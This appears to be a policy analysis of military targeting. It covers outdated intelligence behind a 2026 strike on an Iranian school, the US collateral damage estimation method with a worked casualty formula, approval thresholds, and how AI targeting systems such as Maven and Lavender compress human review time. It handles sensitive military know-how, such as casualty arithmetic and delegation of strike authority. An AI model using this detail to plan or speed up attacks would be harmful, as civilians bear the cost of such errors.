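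Old data is the best supported of the alleged causes, because the satellite images, the UN mission and the anonymous officials all point to it. ARY News, relaying The New York Times in *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), reports that Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Los Angeles Times adds that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people choosing targets would therefore not have seen the warning, although it had been on record for almost seven years.

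The explanation remains partly unclear. The UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials say the building had kept its old military label. Both accounts may be true. A recent photograph could have corrected the label, but confirming the commander's presence would have required fresh intelligence shortly before launch.

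The officials also blame tempo. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, which left less time to finalise the list. The haste probably removed chances to catch the error, but it did not create the error. In the RUSI commentary, Oktenli contrasts the well-prepared Midnight Hammer with authority "improvised at machine tempo" in 2026. But the school was also a planned target. It was a fixed building, and Washington and its ally chose the day the war began. On the evidence so far, Minab looks more like a failure of advance approval than a case of improvised authority replacing it.

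The role of AI is the least certain. Staff used Maven, a targeting and command system made by Palantir, to do in minutes much of the list preparation that used to take hours. According to the officials, some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale information, although it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Nothing public shows that Maven chose the school independently of the wrong label it received. If the officials are right, people skipped a check because they believed Maven had already done it. Palantir has since added a feature that searches the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it.

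The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab.

In October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to hold back the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion.

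### What expiry dates and re-checks would cost

Suppose 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use each year. On a list of 1,000 buildings, fewer than one entry would be wrong a month after the last check, about ten after a year, and about 86 after nine years. The true rate is unknown and surely differs between a missile bunker and an office block, so sensible expiry dates for their entries would differ too.

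If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare each entry with a recent image, 1,000 entries take about 333 hours. Forty-two analysts could do that in one eight-hour day. A team of ten, the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts, would need just over four days. The one person left on that team would need about 42 working days. This is a modest amount of work for a force preparing a war, though cloud or a shortage of satellite time could make it take longer, and an image will not always show what people do inside a building.

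For fixed targets, this work takes no time from the decision window. Removing one doubtful building from a list of 1,000 also does the attacker little harm, since he can strike it later if it proves to be military. The exception is a target that is dangerous to leave alone on the first night, such as an air-defence radar. If expired entries drop off the list automatically, bombers may fly past a radar that staff had no time to re-check. If expired entries stay on by default, the expiry date is only a reminder. A force has to choose between these rules for each kind of target, and it has most reason to let approval lapse for town buildings that pose no immediate threat.

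Information about mobile targets goes stale much sooner. If launchers stay for 30 minutes on average, a launcher has more likely than not moved 21 minutes after it was sighted, so a listed position is almost useless and the pilot has to look for himself. Permission for a kill box can last longer because it covers an area, but refugees may enter after staff have opened the box. Shorter permissions would make staff check for refugees more often, but would occasionally leave gaps between permissions. If staff renewed a six-hour box half an hour late every time, one launcher in thirteen would appear while the box was closed, and the pilot would have to make the 12-minute call. In the earlier example, about two more launchers per hundred would escape as a result.

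Renewing a target's approval also has to involve new evidence. An officer who checks an old approval against the database it came from will usually find that they agree, as the reviewers did before the bombing in Belgrade. A stricter rule would require evidence newer than the last approval, such as a photograph or a report from somebody who knows the place. In Minab, the 2018 photograph would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

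## Collateral damage estimates and approval authority as built-in delay

Once staff have good reason to think a target is military, they must still estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. American forces use a standard method for this, and the result limits which weapon a crew may use and determines how senior the approving official must be. A strike in empty desert can go ahead after a brief check, but one beside a block of flats may have to wait for the Secretary of Defense.

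### The American method

The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), numbered CJCSI 3160.01B. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a successor from July 2024, so some details may have changed. The 2015 edition builds the work around five questions:

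1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within the weapon's reach?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a more senior decision?

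The analyst estimates collateral damage in up to five levels. At each of the first four, he draws a circle around the target and looks for civilian buildings and people inside it. If he finds none, the estimate is "low" and he can stop, but the crew must then use the kind of weapon he assumed. If he finds any, the estimate is "high" and he generally goes on to the next level.

Level 1 uses one large radius that covers almost any conventional weapon. The analyst also checks whether the target has a civilian use, because a factory or power station that serves both civilians and the military goes to level 5 whatever its surroundings. If he has no image from the last 90 days, he must tell the commander about the added risk. At level 2 he assumes a guided weapon, which lands closer to its aimpoint. At level 3 he chooses a particular warhead and fuze. Level 4 normally requires a delayed fuze, so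 that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target and the soil or walls absorb its fragments. The radius then depends on how well the neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast. At level 5 he estimates the casualties.

The restrictions protect civilians, but a bomb that explodes underground may do too little damage to the target, and a pilot who has to approach from a particular direction may have to fly past air defences.

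People can still be hurt in a strike with a "low" estimate. Levels 1 to 3 allow a chance of just under 10 per cent that an unprotected person standing at the edge of the radius will be seriously wounded.

### One strike through the levels

Suppose a militia has its headquarters in a town, between an office block and a block of flats. The buildings and the numbers of people are assumed. The radii below come from *Targeting* (2018), a set of teaching slides from ISMLLW, an international society for military law, but the real values vary by weapon.

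| Level | What the analyst assumes | Radius | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | 500 m | High |
| 2 | A guided weapon | 200 m | High |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | 100 m | High |
| 4 | The same warhead, exploding inside the target | 20 m | High |
| 5 | The level 4 attack, with a count of people nearby | 20 m | 33 casualties by day, 8 by night |

For each building that the level 4 radius reaches, the analyst calculates:

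casualties = (affected floor area / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The floor area is in square feet. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

The office block has 12,000 square feet of floor space, half of it within the radius, and its nearest corner is 8 metres from the aimpoint. With five people per 1,000 square feet by day and half a person by night, the estimate is 30 casualties by day and 3 by night. The flats have 20,000 square feet, a quarter of it within the radius, and begin 12 metres from the aimpoint. With two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night, they add 2.5 casualties by day and 5 by night. The analyst rounds the total up, giving 33 by day and 8 by night. He would also have to count the people in any open-air market within 100 metres, because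 no walls would protect them.

The *non-combatant cut-off value* is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority. The American formula counts the dead and injured together. If the cut-off for this operation is 10, the headquarters gets a "low" estimate with the restriction "Night attack only". If the cut-off is 5, the estimate is "high" at any hour, and the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it. The target in the ISMLLW slides had estimates of 250 by day and 12 by night, and received the same night restriction.

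No public source gives the time needed for each level of collateral damage estimation. The Joint Targeting School allows its students 11.5 hours for 28 practical exercises, or about 25 minutes each. Experienced analysts with prepared images may be faster, and estimates for an unfamiliar neighbourhood may take longer. At 25 minutes each, estimates for 1,000 targets would take 52 analysts an eight-hour day.

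When there is less time, a controller on the ground or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk. It normally excludes level 4, so a controller looking at the militia headquarters could not clear the strike by choosing a buried bomb without help from the trained staff.

Approval can take much longer than estimating collateral damage. Planners told David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, that getting a target approved in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Deptula blamed a rule requiring complete certainty that strikes on some targets would cause no collateral damage.

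### Delay that grows with the expected harm

A uniform wait would delay a strike in the desert as long as one in a town. Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposed strikes are in open country and take five minutes to clear, 15 need a 25-minute estimate, and five need approval that takes 12 hours. The average delay is about 44 minutes. Suppose also that mobile targets in open country stay for 30 minutes on average. If every strike had to wait 44 minutes, 61 of those 80 targets would escape, compared with 12 under the five-minute wait. The five most dangerous strikes would also get far less scrutiny.

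The tiers therefore make better use of delay than a fixed wait of the same average length, provided that the estimate is roughly right. They work badly when staff have misidentified the target. If everyone believes that a family home is an isolated bomb workshop, it gets a low estimate and the strike is approved quickly. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The method does little to correct such errors. The analyst has to confirm that somebody has identified the target but is not responsible for identifying it.

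The cut-off value is disputed. Dorsey objects to it for the same reason she objects to software that quantifies civilian harm, and warns that an early casualty figure can anchor a commander's judgment even after new information arrives. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended it in Defense Daily as a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian deaths. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018.

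Both arguments are reasonable because the limit only determines who considers the strike. A commander who approves a strike just because the estimate is 8 deaths and the limit is 10 has misused the limit, since eight deaths would be excessive for a minor target. But without a limit, an officer under pressure has to decide for himself when a strike is serious enough to refer to a superior. The level of the limit also matters a great deal. If it were 40, the militia headquarters could be bombed at midday without a call to Washington. After the war in Gaza began, Israel reportedly raised its limit for each senior Hamas operative from one civilian to 15, which would have removed higher review from many strikes without changing how staff made the estimates.

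### Iraq in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a team at the air operations centre worked around the clock to estimate collateral damage for urgent targets. High estimates went up the chain of command automatically, in some cases to the Secretary of Defense, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003). The threshold for his approval was 30 expected civilian deaths. General Michael Moseley, the air commander, told reporters that summer that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above this threshold and that Donald Rumsfeld had approved them all.

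Although the approval step never led to a refusal, it may have discouraged staff from proposing the worst strikes, or led them to choose smaller bombs to keep estimated deaths below 30. A count of approvals can't show either effect. But the step did not improve the intelligence on where leaders were. Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that none of 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed the intended person. The Secretary of Defense could weigh 30 deaths against the value of killing a leader, but he was no better able than the staff to know whether the leader was there.

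### The Afghan directives

Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the first stage of the war in Afghanistan, in 2001, the four-star general in charge of U.S. Central Command had to approve every bomb. He said the restrictions had lost the United States a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result.

Later, ground units in trouble could call in aircraft much more freely. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be, but kept the right to self-defence. The UN counted 552 civilians killed by air attacks in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, a drop of 69 per cent over two years in which the foreign force grew and the fighting got worse. The directive was probably an important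 cause, although it took effect halfway through the period and other procedures changed too.

Many soldiers complained that the restrictions left them exposed. Their strongest case is the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009, when insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops in a valley near the Pakistani border. Officers at a nearby headquarters turned down repeated requests for artillery, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters, and the directive did allow supporting fire for troops in danger. But a rule can still leave troops without the fire it permits if officers misread it or fear being punished for breaking it.

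General David Petraeus, who took over in 2010, responded to this problem with a revised directive that forbade subordinates to add restrictions without approval. The directive still required commanders, with some exceptions, to make sure that no civilians were present before they used heavy weapons.

American deaths in Afghanistan rose from 155 in 2008 to 499 in 2010. The number of American troops roughly tripled in the same period, and many of them went to Taliban strongholds, so the increase doesn't show that the directive caused any of the additional deaths. It doesn't rule that out either, because the death rate might have fallen without the directive.

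Sometimes a pilot chooses to hold back without being ordered to. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was escorting an Army convoy in an F-16 when gunmen in a town opened fire on it from four directions. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings in self-defence, but he decided not to because the fire was not hitting the vehicles and his 500-pound bombs would have destroyed nearby houses. An AC-130 gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Waiting allowed the use of a more suitable weapon, but it was acceptable only because the gunmen were missing, whereas another 15 minutes at Ganjgal could have been fatal.

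### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Restraint can also protect soldiers if it prevents later attacks. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro compared Afghan districts with similar trends in violence but different numbers of recent civilian casualties. In an average-sized district, a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks.

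If that estimate is right, preventing ten such incidents would also prevent about 60 violent ones. Attacks rose gradually and only where the harm had occurred, which the researchers took as a sign of revenge. If propaganda had been the cause, violence should have risen elsewhere too.

They found no similar effect in Iraq. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), however, Condra and Shapiro used weekly Iraqi data and found that insurgent attacks increased after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Jason Lyall's study of air strikes in Afghanistan found that attacks increased for at least three months after a strike, whether or not it had killed civilians. Lyall suggested that insurgents were trying to protect their reputation as fighters. If he is right, a more careful strike would not reduce the attacks much, though cancelling the strike might.

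These studies compare places and weeks, and none of them measured how many soldiers died because they were refused support. Their results suggest that restrictions probably save some soldiers' lives, even if they lead to other deaths. But the unit under fire may not benefit, because the soldiers who face fewer attacks next month may be in a different unit. A fair rule would therefore be most restrictive when nobody is in immediate danger, which is roughly how both directives were written.

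### Delegation in Iraq and Syria

The campaign against the Islamic State began with very low tolerance for civilian deaths, as the 45-day approvals in 2015 suggest. By early 2016, according to USA Today, commanders could accept up to ten expected civilian deaths for certain targets in certain areas. In December 2016, as Iraqi forces fought their way into Mosul, the coalition's commander let officers closer to the front approve some strikes without going through a headquarters in Baghdad.

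Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, estimated that coalition strikes killed about three times as many civilians in 2017 as in 2016. The earlier delegation of approval authority may have contributed. But 2017 also saw the heaviest fighting in west Mosul and Raqqa, where hundreds of thousands of people were trapped, and deaths would have risen under the old rules too.

A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. An American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof, and at least 105 civilians died. The Pentagon's investigators found that nobody involved had known there were civilians in the building. They concluded that the bomb had set off explosives the Islamic State had placed there, though some residents disputed this. A general in Baghdad with the same information would probably also have approved the strike. More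 time would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out who was sheltering below the snipers, for instance by asking people who had fled the street.

### Self-defence strikes

The method does not limit a commander's right to self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy. This exception is necessary because a patrol under machine-gun fire can't wait 25 minutes for an estimate. It also gives units a reason to describe their strikes as defensive when they find the review too slow.

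The New York Times reported in 2021 that Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell, had done this in Syria, where it picked targets for the special operations task force fighting the Islamic State. Former members and other officials told the paper that the cell often justified strikes as the defence of allied forces, even when the targets were far from the front. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the task force's strikes said about 80 per cent were called in as self-defence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, said the rate of civilian casualties in Syria was about ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. The self-defence label alone can't explain that gap, since much of the fighting in Syria took place in cities.

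The task force also ordered the strike at Baghuz on 18 March 2019, during the Islamic State's last stand in Syria. Syrian allies had reported being under attack and asked for help. An F-15E dropped three bombs, two of them weighing 2,000 pounds, on people gathered near a river. The task force was using a drone with a standard-definition camera and believed it was seeing only fighters. Staff at the American air operations centre in Qatar were watching sharper video from another drone and saw women and children.

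Before the bombs fell, the two groups didn't share what they were seeing. A formal estimate might not have corrected the mistake, since an analyst with the poorer video would also have counted no civilians. Asking the operations centre might have corrected it, and would have taken much less time. General Michael Garrett reviewed the strike in 2022 and concluded that it had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded 15 other civilians. He found no violation of the rules of engagement. The first military assessment had put the dead at about 70 without establishing how many were fighters, so the number of civilians killed remains uncertain.

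A commander could keep the exception for troops under fire and have someone review every use of it the next day. The review would not delay any strikes, and it would expose a unit that claimed self-defence for targets miles from any friendly soldier.

The method also does not require an estimate for guns of up to 105 millimetres fired directly from the air, because their danger comes mainly from where the rounds land rather than the size of the explosion. Gunships such as the one that helped Cantwell's convoy carry guns of this kind. Their crews must still obey the law of war, but they don't have to work through the tiers when firing these guns.

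### What the estimates leave out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a collateral damage estimate is never a precise casualty count. The method leaves out passers-by and cars that nobody can predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions such as the one investigators blamed in Mosul. Its population tables give typical densities for a type of building, so a family of four and a wedding party in the same house would produce the same estimate unless somebody knew about the wedding.

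Other simplifications can make the estimate too high. Analysts round radii up and assume the least accurate guidance system for each warhead. If any part of a building lies in the inner half of the radius, the formula counts everyone in the affected area as a casualty. In the example, most of the 30 office workers might survive behind a thick wall. This caution protects civilians, but it can also send a safe strike to Washington for approval, and the target may be lost during the delay.

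The best independent evidence on outcomes comes from Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who visited the sites of 103 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They worked in three areas that the Islamic State had held, so the rate may not apply to the whole campaign. Khan later obtained the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties. The military cited misidentification in 4 per cent of the cases it had accepted, but at the sites Khan visited, misidentification accounted for 17 per cent of incidents and nearly a third of civilian casualties.

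These findings show that official counts were far too low, but they do not directly test the estimates, because a strike that killed three civilians may have killed as many as staff predicted. A direct test would compare estimates with results across many strikes. Defense Daily quotes a proposal for such a comparison, partly because it could also show where estimates are too high and give commanders more freedom there. The Pentagon says it already updates the method with data from strikes, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check. If it undercounts the dead, those updates will also use the wrong numbers.

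Better information about who is nearby would probably improve the estimates more than better arithmetic. Palantir has demonstrated software that searches a chosen radius around a target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the no-strike list and can add newer material such as phone locations, social media posts and aid workers' reports. With such software, an analyst could review more evidence in the same 25 minutes, though somebody still has to choose the sources and judge whether they are current.

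### The changes since 2025

CBS News reported that in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relaxed the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones and gave commanders more authority to approve them. In a speech to senior officers that September he promised to do away with "stupid rules of engagement".

The Trump administration also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to create. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration could not abolish the centre without a change in the law. But the Pentagon could cut staff elsewhere, as it had at Central Command before the Minab school strike.

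The first large campaign after the change was in Yemen. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed by American strikes there in 52 days in the spring of 2025, compared with 258 in the previous 23 years. American forces attacked far more targets than in earlier operations, including a fuel port where dozens of people died, so the count doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules.

The estimation method has survived. In 2026 the Joint Targeting School still teaches it in a five-day course, and students must score at least 80 per cent in both final exams. But the analysts it trains work from a target identification and choice of weapon that others give them. The civilian-protection teams were among the few people in a headquarters with time to question the identification. Removing them saves time only if someone was waiting for their answer, and nobody was waiting for one before the Minab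 strike.

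## AI-generated targets and the time left to review each one

As the Pentagon cut the staff who could question a target's identification, its software made targets much easier to propose. Analysts working manually spend hours searching video and gathering records before proposing a target, so the reviewing officer seldom has a queue. A decision support system can do much of that work in seconds. If it produces many more *nominations* (proposals to attack a particular target), human review becomes the slowest stage.

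### The arithmetic of review

The number of reviewers a force needs on duty depends on how fast nominations arrive and how long each review takes:

reviewers = nominations per hour × minutes per review / 60

| Nominations | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | 6 | 167 | 417 |
| 5,000 a day | 2 | 35 | 87 |
| 1,000 a day | 1 | 7 | 18 |

The last column uses the 25 minutes that American students get for an exercise in estimating collateral damage. A force would need three times as many people to fill these posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts.

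A headquarters with twenty reviewers who each spend ten minutes per target can review 120 targets an hour. If 1,000 nominations arrive in one hour and none after that, reviewing them all will take more than eight hours. A bunker will still be there at the end, but a mobile launcher almost certainly won't. The headquarters can find more reviewers, set the software to nominate fewer targets, or shorten the reviews. Shortening the reviews costs no extra money and is hard for outsiders to notice.

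It could also review in two stages. Six people spend 20 seconds on each of the 1,000 nominations and throw out 900 that are plainly wrong or not worth a weapon. Another 17 spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 100. That takes 23 people instead of 167. A 20-second check is much less dangerous if reviewers can use it only to reject targets, because they may then discard a real target by mistake but cannot approve a false one.

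### What Maven's numbers count

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to recognise objects in drone video and other images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google, an early partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir stepped in. "Maven's output" can mean very different things, because the name now covers both the recognition algorithms and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many feeds on one display and supports the rest of the targeting process.

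The least of these is a *detection*, in which the software marks something in an image as, say, a vehicle. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to decide during the raid whether the men inside were enemies.

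Published claims about output differ widely. One account gives 1,000 targets an hour, and another gives 1,000 a day, later rising to 5,000. The hourly figure matches a goal of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, described in a 2024 CSET study, to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the hourly claim comes from that goal, it confuses the number of decisions the corps hoped to make with the number of targets produced. The daily figures also seem to describe how many targets a staff could handle rather than how many it attacked. The claims needn't conflict, since a staff that handled 1,000 targets an hour for only five hours would reach 5,000 in the day, but none of them is a count of strikes.

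Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) give the best-known figure in *Beyond Targeting*, writing that 20 members of the corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first experiment with the system, in 2020, had not gone especially well, so the improvement was quick. They also note that planning air attacks is much more complex than the Army's targeting with artillery and missiles, so the ratio may not hold for an air campaign.

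The ratio doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a target. If 20 people handled 1,000 nominations an hour and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. With 1,000 a day and all 20 posts filled around the clock, they would have almost 29 minutes. In its comparison, the Army described the saving as fewer people. If it had kept 200 of the 2,000, it would still have cut the staff by 90 per cent, and each target could have had ten times as much human attention as it gets from 20.

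### A thousand targets in a day

The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran counts attacks, or about one target every 86 seconds. Staff could check fixed targets before the war began, so the time available for review was not limited to that interval.

Review comes under more pressure once the prepared list runs out and staff depend on targets found that day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite press reports and Central Command's statements as signs that AI made the high tempo possible. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for Maven. The strike count doesn't show how long staff spent on the nominations they approved or how many they rejected, since a thousand strikes could come from 1,100 nominations or from 10,000.

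### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most specific allegation about review time concerns Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects in the early weeks of the war. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some of them said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to them, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent correct, and then let officers rely on the list.

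The 37,000 figure counts people on a list, not strikes. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them did not belong there. If one in five of those people were women, the 20-second check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 men wrongly marked, because it only tests whether the target is male.

One officer said he had handled dozens of targets a day in this way. Sixty checks take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and would take five hours at five minutes each. If his account is accurate, the number of targets did not by itself force him to hurry, though other duties may have. More likely, he hurried because his superiors had already decided the list was good enough, and extra staff would not have changed that decision.

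The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own directives. That requirement is a rule, while the officers were describing what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An officer could record a 20-second look as an independent examination. Six anonymous witnesses can't establish how common such looks were, and the military gave no review times in its reply.

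### Where the saved time goes

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, wrote on 11 March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" but that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Supporters of these systems argue that this leaves people more time for judgment. The argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose an analyst spends 25 minutes on a target, 15 looking for images and records and ten weighing them. If software does the search, the analyst can still spend ten minutes weighing the evidence on each target and handle two and a half times as many.

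Beyond that point, each additional nomination leaves less time for the others. With ten times as many nominations, the same analyst has two and a half minutes for each, a quarter of the time he used to spend on judgment alone. Whether AI frees time therefore depends on how many nominations a commander asks for.

Slow reviews were not always careful either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and an American aircraft's 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, among the mistakes that large staffs and rigorous procedures failed to prevent. They expect AI to speed up ammunition supply and air planning, with fewer people and no loss of human judgment. This is a forecast about tools they propose, not a measurement of how staff use Maven.

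Critics responded at a hearing of a House of Representatives human rights commission in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). On this view, an officer who only has time to click "accept" would satisfy Cooper's promise without making much of a decision. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but they did not measure how targeting staff behave.

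The hearing aired the worry about review time more than it tested it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir, which would know how long reviews take.

### Somalia before and after Maven

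In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in one theatre. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project they rely on, the military introduced Maven's recognition algorithms at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi, the study's author, compared the alleged American strikes Airwars recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

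| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. That rise in the rate is the better test of whether targeting became less careful, but it is not strong evidence. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and about 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in four.

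The change in rules is a bigger problem for attributing the increase in strikes to Maven. In March 2017 Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the target had to be a threat to the United States. The earlier rules had also required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Strikes surged from April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, so Maven can't have started the increase. It may have helped to sustain the increase, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. During the same period, officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

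The looser rules already applied during part of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. A theatre where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive would have been a useful control. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as one because Maven reached them in the same month.

According to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, which used data from around 2023, Airwars sometimes attributes strikes to the United States when the sources do not directly implicate it. This would matter little to the comparison of counts if the share of such strikes stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

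Shabibi writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and concedes that other factors contributed to the rise. The data support this conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused any of the deaths or how long anyone reviewed a target. They also concern an early version of Maven. According to Manson, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10, though these figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military had recorded the first training footage. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply includes no figures.

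### Records that would settle it

Finding out whether staff spend the saved time on review would require the system's logs. The most useful records are the time between an officer opening a nomination and approving it, and the sources the officer viewed in between. If Maven frees time for judgment, that interval should stay the same or lengthen as staff adopt the system, and it should not drop sharply on the busiest days.

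A rejection rate is harder to interpret, because an officer who rejects 1 per cent of nominations may have very accurate software or may not be checking them. One way to tell is to plant false nominations, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Approval from reviewers who catch 45 of 50 planted errors is much better evidence that a target is valid than approval from reviewers who catch five. It is safer to do this in an exercise, since a planted target in a live system could have a bomb assigned to it.

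The American military may not record whether it used AI in a particular strike. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior official said at the time that AI had helped to find the targets for the strikes that included this one. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, nobody can compare strikes on AI-nominated targets with other strikes, or check whether reviewers treated them differently.

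Three Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon's and the intelligence agencies' inspectors general to investigate two reported failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One is the strike on the school in Minab. In the other, American special operations forces in the Pacific allegedly circulated intelligence containing something an AI had made up, and the military called off an operation to intercept a target. Neither failure has been independently confirmed. The second would be especially worth examining because, if the reports are right, somebody caught the error in time, and investigators could find out who did, what made them doubt the intelligence and how long they had.

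## Proposals for a minimum deliberation time

Logs can show that a review took 20 seconds, but only after the attack. A legislature could instead require a minimum deliberation time before any attack. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the US Congress to set that minimum at five seconds.

### Five seconds by law

ARI's plan would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. An operational commander could waive the wait if a mission required it, but Congress would have to receive notice. Defensive systems that cannot wait that long would be exempt. The armed services could require longer waits, for instance where many civilians live nearby. ARI also wants AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon buys them. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable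 uses.

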